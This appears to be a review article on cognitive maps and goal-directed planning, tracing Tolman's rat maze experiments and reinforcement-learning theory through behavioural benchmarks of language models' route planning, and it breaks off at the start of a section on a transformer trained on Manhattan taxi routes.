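# Behavioral tests of cognitive maps and goal-directed planning in language models

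## Cognitive maps, planning and habit in animal and human experiments

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places, states or items connect, which an animal, person or machine can use to reach goals and take routes it never trained on. The psychologist Edward Tolman made the term famous in a 1948 article on how rats find their way through mazes. In most tests for such maps, the experimenter lets the subject learn an environment, then changes the environment or the value of a reward and observes the subject's first choices afterward. Choices that already fit the new situation suggest planning, meaning that the subject works out what its actions will lead to, while choices that change only gradually, with new experience, suggest habit. Researchers have recently adapted several of these tests for large language models.

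An agent that plans and an agent that acts from habit can behave identically for thousands of trials in an unchanging environment, where the distinction between them hardly matters. The distinction is useful because it should predict what an agent does when its circumstances change.

### Mazes without food

Many American psychologists of the 1920s thought that learning occurred when reward strengthened the link between a stimulus and a response. On that view, a rat that finds nothing at the end of a maze should not get better at running it. H. C. Blodgett, at the University of California, tested this in *The effect of the introduction of reward upon the maze performance of rats* (1929). Hungry rats ran a maze of six T-shaped junctions once a day. At each junction, one arm led onward and the other to a dead end, and entering a dead end counted as an error. One group found food at the end of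 the maze from the first day. Another group found none until day seven, and a smaller group found none until day three. On days without food in the maze, these rats ate later in their home cages. Their errors hardly fell while the maze had no food. Right after a group's first meal in the maze, its errors fell steeply, to about the level of the rats that had been fed there from the start.

Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a longer version in 1930, with fourteen junctions. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* lists the three groups of rats: hungry and rewarded, hungry and not rewarded, and hungry and not rewarded until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook plot of the errors over seventeen days, shows the rewarded rats improving steadily and the never-rewarded rats improving a little. The rats first rewarded on day 11 performed like the never-rewarded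 group for the first ten days, then made far fewer errors on day 12. One meal is unlikely to have taught them fourteen correct turns, so they must have learned most of the layout during those ten days, before they had any use for it. Psychologists call this latent learning, which means learning something that is of no use in the current task but can be used in a later one.

The usual conclusion from Tolman's work, that learning can occur without reinforcement (Ormrod, 2008), is slightly stronger than the data support. The never-rewarded rats improved somewhat, so something in the maze, such as getting out at the end of a run, may have worked as a mild reward. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks published between 1948 and 2004, lists among their persistent errors the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no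 reinforcement. Reynolds (1945) and Meehl and MacCorquodale (1949) tried Blodgett's design and did not reproduce the result, although several other laboratories did. One suggested reason is that the failed attempts used dry food pellets, whereas Blodgett had used wet mash.

A habit theorist could also plausibly explain the sudden drop on day 12. If even a faint reward builds a habit, and the size of the reward affects only how keenly the animal performs it, then ten days of faint reward would teach the rats the right turns, and a real meal would motivate them to make those turns. Clark Hull, the most influential habit theorist of the period, had moved to roughly this theory by 1952. Under it, the rats need no map. To answer this theory, an experimenter needs a situation in which none of the trained turns is correct.

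### Shortcuts, detours and a devalued pellet

Shortcuts and detours create that situation. In a detour test, the experimenter blocks a familiar route to see whether the subject finds a valid alternative without new training. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik built a maze with a short, a medium and a long path from the start to the food. The short and medium paths merged before reaching the food. The rats learned to take the short path, and to use the medium one when a barrier blocked the short one before the merge. The experimenters then moved the barrier to the merged stretch, which blocked both paths. After running into it and returning to the start, most of the rats took the long path rather than the medium one, their trained second choice.

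Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) used the famous sunburst maze to test whether rats could find a shortcut. Rats learned to cross a round table, enter an alley on its far side and follow several bends to food. The experimenters then closed the alley and added eighteen new paths radiating from the table. About 36 percent of the rats chose the one path that ended close to where the food had been, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. This suggests that the rats knew where the food was and had not just memorized turns, but a lamp had shone along the last stretch of the old route, so they could have steered by it without a map. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a review published in Korean, reports that several later studies failed to replicate the sunburst result and that psychology textbooks leave out this follow-up work. The review also cites Bennett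 (1996), who argued that the idea of a cognitive map was no longer useful, and Benhamou (1996), who argued that researchers should stop assuming that mammals form one.

Tolman brought this work together in *Cognitive maps in rats and men* (1948), where he likened the brain to a map control room and rejected the comparison with a telephone exchange that connects incoming calls to outgoing ones. He also distinguished narrow maps, which cover a single route, from broad maps, which include the surroundings. Both work equally well while the animal starts from the usual place, but only the broad map helps if the start is moved or a passage is closed. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, reads the article as part of a continuing argument among behaviorists and disputes the common description of it as psychology's break with behaviorism, the school that confined itself to observable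 behavior.

Cognitive maps need not represent physical space. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the theory used below, describes an experiment by Garvert and colleagues (2017) in which people watched pictures of objects in an order that looked random. A hidden network determined which object could follow which. Activity in the hippocampus and the neighboring entorhinal cortex, regions that matter for navigation, came to mirror that network. Later tests for language models can therefore replace rooms with acquaintances or household objects and still test for a cognitive map.

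The other classic manipulation changes the value of the reward and keeps the layout the same. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the two kinds by pairing it with a nausea-inducing injection, and tested the rats on the lever without delivering any pellets. Rats averse to the earned pellets pressed less than rats averse to the free ones.

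The missing pellets matter a great deal in this design, which goes by the name of outcome devaluation: making a reward worthless after an action has been trained to earn it, then testing the action without feedback. A rat that pressed, tasted the bad pellet and then stopped would show only that it can learn from a bad taste. With nothing delivered, a drop in pressing has to come from what the rat already has in its head about what the lever produces. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, take exactly this as the dividing line. Behavior that follows the new worth of the outcome is goal-directed, and behavior that carries on regardless is habit. (Later work found that long training often pushes animals from the goal-directed kind toward habit.)

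### Three ways to value a choice

"Habit" and "map" can be interpreted in many ways, so since the 1990s researchers have increasingly borrowed more precise terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward. An agent in state $s$ (a room, say) takes an action $a$. With probability $T(s'|s,a)$ it ends up in a next state $s'$, where it receives a reward $R(s')$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on.

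Model-based control means choosing actions by using a model of what leads to what to work out their consequences at the moment of choice. The agent keeps its own estimates of $T$ and $R$, and finds the value of a state by looking ahead:

$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

State values appear on both sides of the formula because the value of a room depends on the values of the rooms beyond it. The agent has to unroll the formula step by step until it reaches the rewards, which is flexible but slow. In the standard method described by Carvalho and colleagues, one sweep of this calculation takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

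Model-free control means choosing actions by stored values or response strengths built up from past reward, without consulting a model of consequences. A common version, Q-learning, keeps one number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and adjusts it after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,\big[R(s')+\gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the agent's stored value, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of that difference to correct. The update does not use $T$. To choose an action, the agent picks the one with the largest stored value, which takes very little computation. However, each step corrects only the value of the action just taken in the state just left. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) note in *Navigation through the complex world* that the typical result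 in a maze is a policy that is good overall but still sends the animal up a blocked path.

For a long time these two exhausted the usual menu, and many psychologists equated them with goal-directed action and habit. Peter Dayan added a third option in 1993. A successor representation is a stored prediction of which states will follow from each state, kept separate from what those states are worth. Write $M(s,\tilde s)$ for the number of future visits to state $\tilde s$ that the agent expects when it starts from $s$ and behaves as usual, with later visits discounted. Then

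$$V(s)=\sum_{\tilde s} M(s,\tilde s)\,R(\tilde s)$$

The agent multiplies the expected number of visits to each state by the reward there and adds the products. It doesn't need to look ahead, because $M$ already contains the result of looking ahead. The agent can learn $M$ from experience with the same kind of error correction as in Q-learning, except that it corrects errors in predicting which states it will reach rather than how much reward it will get. But $M$ combines many single steps into totals, so if one of those steps changes, the agent has no record of the individual steps from which to recompute the totals.

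A Q-learner in Tolman and Honzik's maze would learn nothing during ten days without food or any substitute for it, because every reward, and therefore every prediction error, is zero. On day 11 it finds food and corrects the value of the last junction only. The run on day 12 corrects the junction before that, and so on back toward the start, at about one junction per run. The rats needed only one rewarded run. Variants of model-free learning that credit a whole run at once would be faster, though they would also credit the wrong turns. A successor learner does much better, because visits accumulate in $M$ whether or not there is food in the end box. On day 11 it only has to add one reward to give every junction a sensible value. Latent learning is therefore hard to explain with simple model-free control, but it is not specific evidence of planning.

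### Six rooms, worked through

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) describes a small environment for language models that can also be used to show where the three learners differ. From a lobby, one can enter room 1 or room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which has a chest with 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which has a chest with 50 dollars.

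Suppose each learner has walked both routes often enough that what it stores no longer changes. We can set $\gamma$ to 1 because both chests are equally far away, so discounting would shrink both totals by the same factor. The model-free learner stores two numbers for the lobby, 10 for room 1 and 50 for room 2. The successor learner stores one expected visit to room 5 for room 1 and one expected visit to room 6 for room 2, and separately stores what each chest holds. The model-based learner stores the list of doors and what each chest holds. All three learners pick room 2.

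The experimenter then places the learner directly in room 3, and it walks on into room 5 and finds 100 dollars there. In this test, called reward revaluation, the value of an end state changes while the connections stay the same. Back in the lobby, the learner should now choose room 1.

The model-free learner has raised its value for room 3 to 100, but it did not pass through room 1, so its value for room 1 is still 10 and it picks room 2. The model-based learner follows the doors from 1 to 3 to 5, finds a reward of 100, and picks room 1 because room 2 leads to only 50. The successor learner multiplies its one expected visit to room 5 by the new reward, also gets 100, and picks room 1.

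In the other test, transition revaluation, the connections between states change while the rewards stay at the original 10 and 50 dollars. The learner lands in room 3 and finds that its door now opens onto room 6, then lands in room 4 and finds that its door now opens onto room 5. Room 1 now leads to 50 dollars and room 2 to 10, so the right choice is again room 1.

The model-based learner swaps two entries in its list of doors, follows the doors from the lobby, calculates 50 dollars for room 1 and 10 for room 2, and picks room 1. The model-free learner has new values for rooms 3 and 4 but old ones for rooms 1 and 2, so it picks room 2. The successor learner now makes the same mistake. It has corrected its predictions for rooms 3 and 4, but its entry for room 1 still predicts a visit to room 5, because that entry changes only when the learner leaves room 1. It therefore values room 1 at one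 visit times 10 dollars, or 10 dollars, and room 2 at 50.

| Learner | Reward revaluation: value of room 1 / room 2 | Picks | Transition revaluation: value of room 1 / room 2 | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 / 50 | room 2 | 10 / 50 | room 2 |
| Successor representation | 100 / 50 | room 1 | 10 / 50 | room 2 |
| Model-based | 100 / 50 | room 1 | 50 / 10 | room 1 |

A successor learner can adjust to a changed reward as well as a learner that looks ahead, because its stored visits are still accurate. If the doors change, those visits are wrong, and only a learner that remembers the individual doors can work out a new route. Classic devaluation experiments used the easier of these two tests, since they changed the value of an outcome but not what caused it. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a successor representation could therefore explain why a rat stops pressing for a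 spoiled pellet just as well as planning could.

All of this assumes that the learner does not replay its memories. Suppose that after visiting room 3, the learner reactivates an old memory of stepping from room 1 into room 3 and applies its usual update as if the step had just happened. With a learning rate of 1, the model-free value of room 1 becomes the new value of room 3. The successor learner's entry for room 1 takes on the new prediction for room 3, which includes room 6. After replaying both first steps, every learner in the table picks room 1 in both tests. Animals may learn from replay in this way too. When rats rest or sleep, cells in the hippocampus that fire at particular places fire again in the order of past routes, and Mattar and Daw (2018) have modeled such replay as a way of updating the values of earlier places with new information about reward. A correct choice after transition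 revaluation therefore shows that the learner combined its old and new experience at some point, which may have been before the moment of choice.

### How people do

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues ran both tests on people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). They used the same layout as the six rooms, but with pictures instead of rooms, and the two chains ended in 10 dollars and 1 dollar. Participants first learned both chains from the start. They then relearned only the second half of each, with either the rewards or the connections swapped. Finally, they chose between the two starting pictures, which they had not seen since the first phase.

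People adjusted to changes in both rewards and connections, but they adjusted significantly better to changes in rewards. Their adjustment to new connections rules out a pure successor representation, unless it uses replay, and pure planning does not easily explain the gap between the two conditions. A fixed blend of planning and habit would not produce the gap either, because planning succeeds in both conditions and habit fails in both.

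Perhaps people plan all the time but absorb a new connection more slowly than a new reward. The experimenters addressed this possibility with a further condition, policy revaluation, which exploits the fact that $M$ counts visits under the agent's usual behavior. To see how it works, suppose room 3 has another door, leading to an empty room 7. A sensible learner always goes to room 5 for its 10 dollars, so the expected number of visits to room 7 from room 1 settles at zero. The learner then discovers 100 dollars in room 7. Only a reward has changed. A planner sees a route from room 1 to the 100 dollars and takes it. A successor learner multiplies 100 by zero visits, so it still values room 1 at 10 dollars and goes to room 2.

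If people were planners who are just slow with new connections, they should have found this condition as easy as ordinary reward revaluation. It was significantly harder, about as hard as transition revaluation. The experimenters concluded that people combine planning with a successor representation. That seems the best reading of the results, though the pattern is in group performance, and replay between the phases could account for some of the success that the experimenters attributed to planning. Machines should not have to match the purely model-based row of the table to count as planners, since humans can plan and do not match it.

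### Weights and context in a language model

Experimenters in these studies treat a rat as having one memory, but a language model could hold a map in two quite different places, which causes most of the confusion about whether such models plan.

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine this computation. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Fine-tuning changes them through additional training, usually on a smaller and more specialized body of text. The context is the text the model is currently reading: the instructions, the user's messages, any attached documents, and everything the model itself has written so far. A new conversation starts with a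 new context.

In-weights learning is learning that training stores in a model's parameters, or weights, where it remains available in new conversations. In-context learning is using information in the text a model is currently reading, with no change to its weights. A model can learn about the six rooms either way. Researchers can put the whole story into a single prompt and ask for the best room, or they can fine-tune the model on thousands of short texts, each about a single door or chest, and ask the same question in a new conversation without the story. In the prompt, the sentence that connects room 1 to room 3 is a few lines above the one that connects room 3 to room 5, and the model has to combine them. After fine-tuning, the two facts exist only as small changes spread over the weights, and the model may not be able to retrieve and combine them. A model might therefore succeed with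 the prompt and fail after fine-tuning, in which case whether it plans depends on how it learned the facts.

Cases that mix knowledge in the weights with information in the context are perhaps closer to how people use these systems. A model may have a city's streets in its weights and learn from the context that a bridge is closed. Or it may have been trained by reward to choose room 2, and then read in the prompt that somebody has emptied the chest in room 6. This last case most closely resembles that of the rat with the spoiled pellet, since the habit is in the weights and the new information is in the context. A model that plans well from a map in its prompt could still fail this test.

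The two channels also differ in what a success shows. The table above applies to learners without replay, an assumption that is questionable for a rat and nearly meaningless for a prompt. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can draw on every earlier token in its context when it produces a new one, so the sentence about room 1 and room 3 is still available word for word when the question comes. A right answer to transition revaluation in a prompt therefore shows that the model did not reduce the story to visit counts as it read and then lose the original, but few people would have expected a transformer to work that way. When the information about the doors is stored in the weights, the model has no transcript to consult, so the comparison with the animal experiments is closer.

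Many current models write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer, and those steps become part of the context for what comes next. A model that writes that room 1 leads to room 3, that room 3 now leads to room 6, and that room 6 holds 50 dollars has turned a three-step problem into three lookups. Without writing, it has to combine the same facts while computing a single token, in a fixed number of layers. If a model fails when it must reply with only a room number but succeeds when it can write first, it meets the definition of model-based control in the second case, provided that its answer depends on the written steps. It uses a model of what leads to what when it makes the choice, and it does much of the computation in the text.

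## Route-planning questions in text: CogEval and later maze tests

The six-room story comes from the first systematic attempt to give language models the kind of test that Tolman gave rats. Momennejad and colleagues took experiments that people had done with pictures or videos, rewrote them as short texts, and ran them on eight models from 2023, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. Their method, CogEval, is a general way to measure a mental ability in a language model. It involves writing many different tasks that should all need the ability, repeating them, and checking statistically whether success depends on things that shouldn't matter. They concluded that planning had not emerged in any of the models, but the data support a weaker conclusion for GPT-4. The best models of 2026 can find their way through much larger mazes.

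### Six graphs and fifteen tasks

Every CogEval question is based on one of six graphs, which are sets of points with links between them. The smallest is the pair of corridors in the six-room story. Another small one branches like a tree, and a third doubles the length of the corridors and makes some of the moves random. The other three have between 15 and 21 points, grouped into clusters with many links inside them and few between them. The experimenters described the graphs as places, social ties or relations between objects, because a model that has extracted the structure should do equally well whatever the points are called.

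Some of the fifteen tasks ask for a route of one, two, three or more steps. Others ask for the route to the largest reward, and the rest change the environment before asking a question. The six-room story ends with "Which room will you choose to make the most money?" The revaluation questions then introduce the changes described earlier and ask about the lobby again. In a detour question, a new room 7 leads through room 8 to the 50 dollars in room 6, and the usual door to that money is blocked. Some versions of the shortcut and detour questions also allow teleportation. All of these tasks rely on in-context learning, since the prompt contains the whole map.

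The experimenters asked the questions at three settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. They report 30 answers per question and temperature for the OpenAI models and one for each of the others. But the supplement by Momennejad and colleagues lists between 1 and 30 answers per combination, with an average of 7.1, so some scores rest on few answers. Temperature had no detectable effect on the scores. The graph affected them more than the task or the choice of model did, which is evidence against a general planning ability.

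The models had probably never seen the questions, which is a strength of the design. The original experiments contained no text, and GPT-4 could not draw their mazes when the experimenters pointed it to the published figures. But the prompts have been public since 2023, so current models may have seen them. A perfect score on the original wording would therefore be weaker evidence from a current model than from the models first tested.

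### What GPT-4 scored

Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the possible correct items it contains. GPT-4's average scores on ten of the tasks were as follows.

| Task | GPT-4's mean score |
|---|---|
| One-step route | 0.99 |
| Two-step route | 0.82 |
| Three-step route | 0.55 |
| Route of *n* steps, up to the longest in the graph | 0.47 |
| Route to the largest reward, nothing changed | 0.58 |
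| Reward revaluation | 0.67 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 |
| Shortcut without teleportation | 0.56 |
| Detour without teleportation | 0.55 |

GPT-4 did worse as routes got longer, as one would expect of a system that assembles routes and sometimes makes mistakes. The revaluation scores are harder to interpret. Tolman's rats had mastered the maze before anyone moved a barrier, so their behavior afterward was evidence of how they had learned it. GPT-4 scored 0.58 on finding the largest reward before anything had changed, so a score of 0.67 or 0.60 after a change can't show that the change caused its errors.

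The averages also hide a lot of variation. The paper lists a "standard error" beside each mean, such as 0.42 for transition revaluation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard error that large would mean the average came from only one or two answers, so these figures are almost certainly standard deviations. The largest possible standard deviation around a mean of 0.60 is 0.49. GPT-4 therefore scored near 0 or 1 on most questions rather than near the mean, probably because it could handle some graphs and not others.

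A successor learner, one of the three kinds in the six-room example, would do well on reward revaluation and badly on both transition and policy revaluation. GPT-4's low score on policy revaluation fits that, but its score on transition revaluation does not. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 0.57, 0.59 and 0.18 on reward, transition and policy revaluation, so it did slightly better with changed connections than with changed rewards. None of the three learners produces this pattern. The number of answers from each graph differed from task to task, so I would not base a new theory on these results.

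### Guessing, wording and the missing human baseline

After the changes in the six-room story, the model chooses between two rooms, so pure guessing scores 0.50. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance $c$ of being right. Its score is then

$$s = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 0.60 on questions with two options means it knew the answer 20 percent of the time. If it had to name one room out of fifteen, the same score would mean it knew the answer 57 percent of the time. No single chance level applies to CogEval's averages, because they mix small graphs with large ones. On the six rooms alone, a score near 0.60 would be little better than guessing between two options.

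The wording of the questions also causes problems. Both revaluation questions in the six-room story move the right answer from room 2 to room 1, so a model that switches its answer after any change gets full marks. An experimenter could detect this by raising the chest in room 5 from 10 dollars to only 20, which should leave the answer unchanged. One of the shortcut questions is ambiguous. It adds a door from the lobby to room 7, which leads straight to the 50 dollars in room 6, and asks which room leads to the most money. But room 2 still leads to the same 50 dollars, and the question never mentions distance. GPT-4 scored 0.56 on shortcuts of this kind and 1.00 when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. That instruction may have helped it plan, or only helped it interpret the question.

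There are also no human scores on the written versions to compare with the models' results. In the human experiments, people encountered the states one at a time and took the test only after they had shown signs of learning, whereas the models got a written description and no chance to explore. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. People would presumably make mistakes too if they had to remember a list of links between fifteen rooms without pen and paper.

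### Knowing the connections and finding a route

The evidence against planning comes mostly from the clustered graphs, where the models used connections that did not exist, took longer routes than necessary or went around in loops. Over 20 percent of GPT-4's four-step plans contained invented connections. When asked for the shortest path to a point one cluster away, GPT-4 failed in all 30 attempts at temperature 0 and succeeded in at most 10 percent at higher temperatures. The 30 attempts at temperature 0 count for little more than one, because the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Yet the models did well when asked only to list which points were connected.

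Momennejad and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the prompts contain. The six-room story describes both corridors from start to finish, so when a door changes, the model only has to replace one step in a route it has already been given. The prompt for a clustered graph lists single links, and the model has to assemble the route itself, which is much closer to what planning means in reinforcement learning. Graph size does not explain the difference, since the models did worse on the seven-point tree than on the longer corridors, which have about twice as many points.

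This is a good argument against reading much into success on the six rooms, but a weaker argument that GPT-4 had no map. A model that gets each step wrong with a probability of only 5.4 percent, independently of the other steps, will make at least one error in about a fifth of its four-step plans, because $1-0.946^4 \approx 0.20$. A model with a fairly accurate map that didn't check its plans would therefore produce the reported rate of invented connections. Even some agents built with a learned model of their environment fail reward revaluation, so failure doesn't prove that such a model is missing.

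A follow-up by an overlapping team helps to separate knowledge of the map from the ability to search it for a route. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) gave GPT-4 a clustered graph of 15 rooms and asked for complete routes from 13 starting points, which are almost impossible to guess. Without examples, GPT-4 solved 54 percent of the problems that required finding the largest reward, 54 percent of the detour problems and 31 percent of the reward revaluation problems. With two worked examples in the prompt, it solved 91, 69 and 54 percent, respectively.

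The weights and the map were the same in both cases, so GPT-4 could use the map better than its first scores suggested. Part of the improvement came from the particular examples, though. When the examples came from a small tree instead of the 15-room graph, GPT-4 solved 65 percent of the largest-reward problems, which suggests that worked routes through the same rooms revealed some of the answers. GPT-4 also still did worse after a change than before one. Each task had 13 problems, so the gap between detours and reward revaluation is about two problems and means little. A general description of a search algorithm had helped GPT-4 much less in the original study, where Momennejad and colleagues found small and inconsistent gains.

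Mondal and colleagues then divided planning among several copies of GPT-4. One copy proposed moves, another checked whether each move used a real connection, and a third estimated how far the resulting room was from the goal. An ordinary program used their answers to search two moves ahead. This system solved every largest-reward problem and proposed no invalid moves on any of the graph tasks, but on reward revaluation it did about as well as GPT-4 with worked examples. The checking copy had the same weights as the GPT-4 that had been inventing connections. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the later journal version, describes models as often able to do the separate steps but poor at coordinating them.

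GPT-4 could tell real connections from false ones but did not reliably use that knowledge while writing a route. This suggests that its errors came from trouble using the map rather than from lacking one. Because programmers supplied the search procedure, the planning should be credited to the whole system, not to GPT-4 alone. "No emergent planning" is a fair description of unaided GPT-4 on clustered graphs, as long as it is not taken to mean that the model had failed to register how the rooms connect.

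### Exploring instead of reading

The animals in Tolman's experiments had to learn their way around, a step that a model skips when it reads a finished description. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the original experiments with a benchmark called SPACE, which showed models a step-by-step walkthrough of an environment and then tested what they could do with it. The researchers built ten layouts and presented them as first-person images, as small overhead maps centered on the current position, and as the same maps made of text characters.

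In the shortcut task, the walkthrough reaches the goal by a roundabout route, and the model must then find a shorter one it has not seen. A run that reaches the goal scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and a failed run scores zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 6.4 percent with first-person images, 25.9 percent with overhead images and 26.6 percent with text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0, 13.7 and 20.0 percent. An average of about 26 percent could mean that the model took the shortest path in about a quarter of runs and failed the rest, or that it always reached the goal by a path nearly four times as long as the shortest.

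These scores are poor, but they do not show that the models memorized routes instead of building maps. A model that had memorized routes would retrace a familiar path well and fail at shortcuts. In a companion task, the models only had to retrace the path from the walkthrough, which was already the shortest one. GPT-4o scored 27.5 percent on this task with text, about the same as on shortcuts. A rat that could not run the trained route would not have been given the detour test. GPT-4o's problem likewise arose before the difference between a route and a map could matter.

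SPACE also tests map knowledge more directly by asking the model to pick the correct sketch of the environment out of four. After a text walkthrough, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 51.7 percent of the time, where chance is 25 percent. People scored 66.7 percent with the same text and 100 percent with overhead images. Ramakrishnan and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Not yet", which was reasonable for models of 2024. They tested people only on the multiple-choice tasks, so there is no human score for the shortcuts.

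### Mazes for reasoning models

The biggest change since then is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), Rodríguez Salgado gave 19 model configurations pictures of mazes and asked for the exact shortest path, or for a statement that no path exists. On the main set of 100 mazes, with grids of up to 13 by 13 squares, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 with a medium amount of reasoning and 15 with reasoning switched off. Eight of those 15 were nearly empty grids that required little more than moving in a straight line.

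Some of the mazes have no solution. These are particularly informative because a model has to rule out every path and can't just find a plausible one. In a group of 14 such mazes, GPT-5.5 got 2 right without reasoning and all 14 with it. That would be hard to explain unless the model did most of its searching in the written reasoning.

Rodríguez Salgado is more skeptical, and argues that the models turn the picture into a grid of text and then try out paths one step at a time, a brute-force search unlike the way a person traces a route by eye. The evidence is clearest for Anthropic's Claude models, which list the grid row by row in their visible reasoning and back up when they hit a wall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this even when the prompt told it not to. In a cognitive-map test, though, writing down a map and searching through it still counts as model-based control, even if it is slow and unlike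 human vision. The study also did not time any people, so its contrast with effortless human tracing is an assumption.

GPT-5.5 solved only four of ten harder mazes on 20-by-20 grids. Rodríguez Salgado attributes this to the search becoming too large for the space available for reasoning, but the model hit the token limit in only two of the six failures. In another, it said a solvable maze was impossible, and in the remaining three it gave the right length but a path that did not match the answer key. The answer key lists at most 50 shortest paths per maze, so on grids this large some correct paths might have been marked wrong.

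In one task from the *MindTopo* benchmark (Ge, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), models see a maze and must identify which marked points are reachable from a given point. Some questions require them to identify which walls to remove to connect two separated points, so they have to work out the effects of a change that has not happened. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 71 percent of this task correctly, while random answers would get about 4 percent. The next best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, got 33 percent. GPT-5.5 got 9 percent, although it had solved nearly all of Rodríguez Salgado's mazes, so a model's score on one maze test is a poor guide to its score on another.

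People still do better than the models on MindTopo. In an earlier release, human scores ranged from 83 to 100 percent across its tasks, and the best model trailed people even on the easy level. Ge and colleagues also found that all 13 models they tested scored lower on planning than on reasoning, with GPT-6 Astra averaging 50 percent on planning and 60 percent on reasoning. The planning tasks are different puzzles from the reasoning tasks, such as rotating pipes until they connect or untangling ropes, and random play almost never solves them. The gap therefore doesn't show that the models understand a maze but can't act on it.

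These newer tests show that the best models can search an unfamiliar map, an ability that CogEval doubted in the models of 2023. They provide less evidence about flexibility, because Rodríguez Salgado's mazes never change after the model has solved them, and MindTopo asks about removing walls without first training the model on the old layout.

### The same maze in two formats

A cognitive map should be usable however its owner came by it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested this by giving four models the same mazes in two written forms. One was a list of connections between numbered squares. The other was a drawing made of characters, with a hash sign for each piece of wall. They used 50 mazes of each size, from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9, and tried a plain prompt as well as one that told the model to think step by step. The results for the smallest mazes,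 in percent solved, were:

| Model | List, plain | List, step by step | Drawing, plain | Drawing, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 86 | 34 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 78 | 0 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 74 | 16 | 30 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86 percent when given the list but only 34 percent when given the drawing. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on tricks tied to one representation and lack a robust spatial model. But with the plain prompt, Gemini did better on the drawing than on the list, and GPT-5-mini did equally well on both. Step-by-step reasoning helped Gemini greatly with the list but not at all with the drawing.

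The scoring may explain some of this. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference path exactly, but the mazes contain loops and can have several valid routes. On 5-by-5 mazes in list form, GPT-5-mini correctly answered all 200 true-or-false questions about which of two points was closer by path, but it matched the reference path in only about 30 percent of mazes. Comparing path lengths perfectly is hard without being able to find the paths, so either GPT-5-mini found other valid routes or something about writing out the full path caused errors.

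The two formats may also differ in difficulty. In the printed example of the list format, all 25 squares of the maze are open and the walls lie between them. A drawing that uses whole characters for walls needs extra rows and columns, so the model has more to read and may have to convert positions in the drawing back into numbered squares.

Even if the gap is entirely real, it has at least two explanations. The model may fail to extract the connections from the drawing, or it may extract them and fail to use them. In Rodríguez Salgado's study, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of 100 mazes from pictures and 90 when it got the correct grid as text, so most of its trouble was evidently in reading the picture. People are also sensitive to format. In SPACE, their accuracy at recognizing a map dropped from 100 to 66.7 percent when the walkthrough came as text characters instead of images, which nobody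 takes as evidence that people lack cognitive maps.

Li and colleagues also argue that models fail to build up knowledge of a maze, because when the same question came up twice, Gemini worked through the whole search again instead of referring to its earlier answer. But a planner would also recompute the answer from the map. In the smallest mazes, Gemini's accuracy also rose from 94 percent the first time to 98 percent on the repeated question.

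Sensitivity to format does count against the stronger claim that a model turns any description of a maze into one common map and then plans from it equally well. Gemini 2.5 Flash does not do that. A follow-up test could show where it goes wrong by having the model convert the drawing into a list of connections, checking the list for errors, and then asking for a route. Errors in the list would point to a problem with reading the drawing, but if the list was correct and the route still failed, the problem would be in the search, as it was for GPT-4 on CogEval's clustered graphs.

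## Detours in a transformer trained on taxi routes

In the maze tests above, the map was in the prompt. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested transformers that had to store any map they had in their weights. They trained the models from scratch only on turn-by-turn taxi directions for Manhattan, then forced them off their chosen routes. Most of the models failed badly. Researchers still disagree about whether the best model lacked a proper map or had one but lost track of its position on it.

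### Three ways to learn Manhattan

The street network in the study has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, each labeled with one of eight compass directions. A ride is a short text that gives the start, the destination, a list of directions such as north or southeast, and an end marker. The models learned by predicting the next token in these texts.

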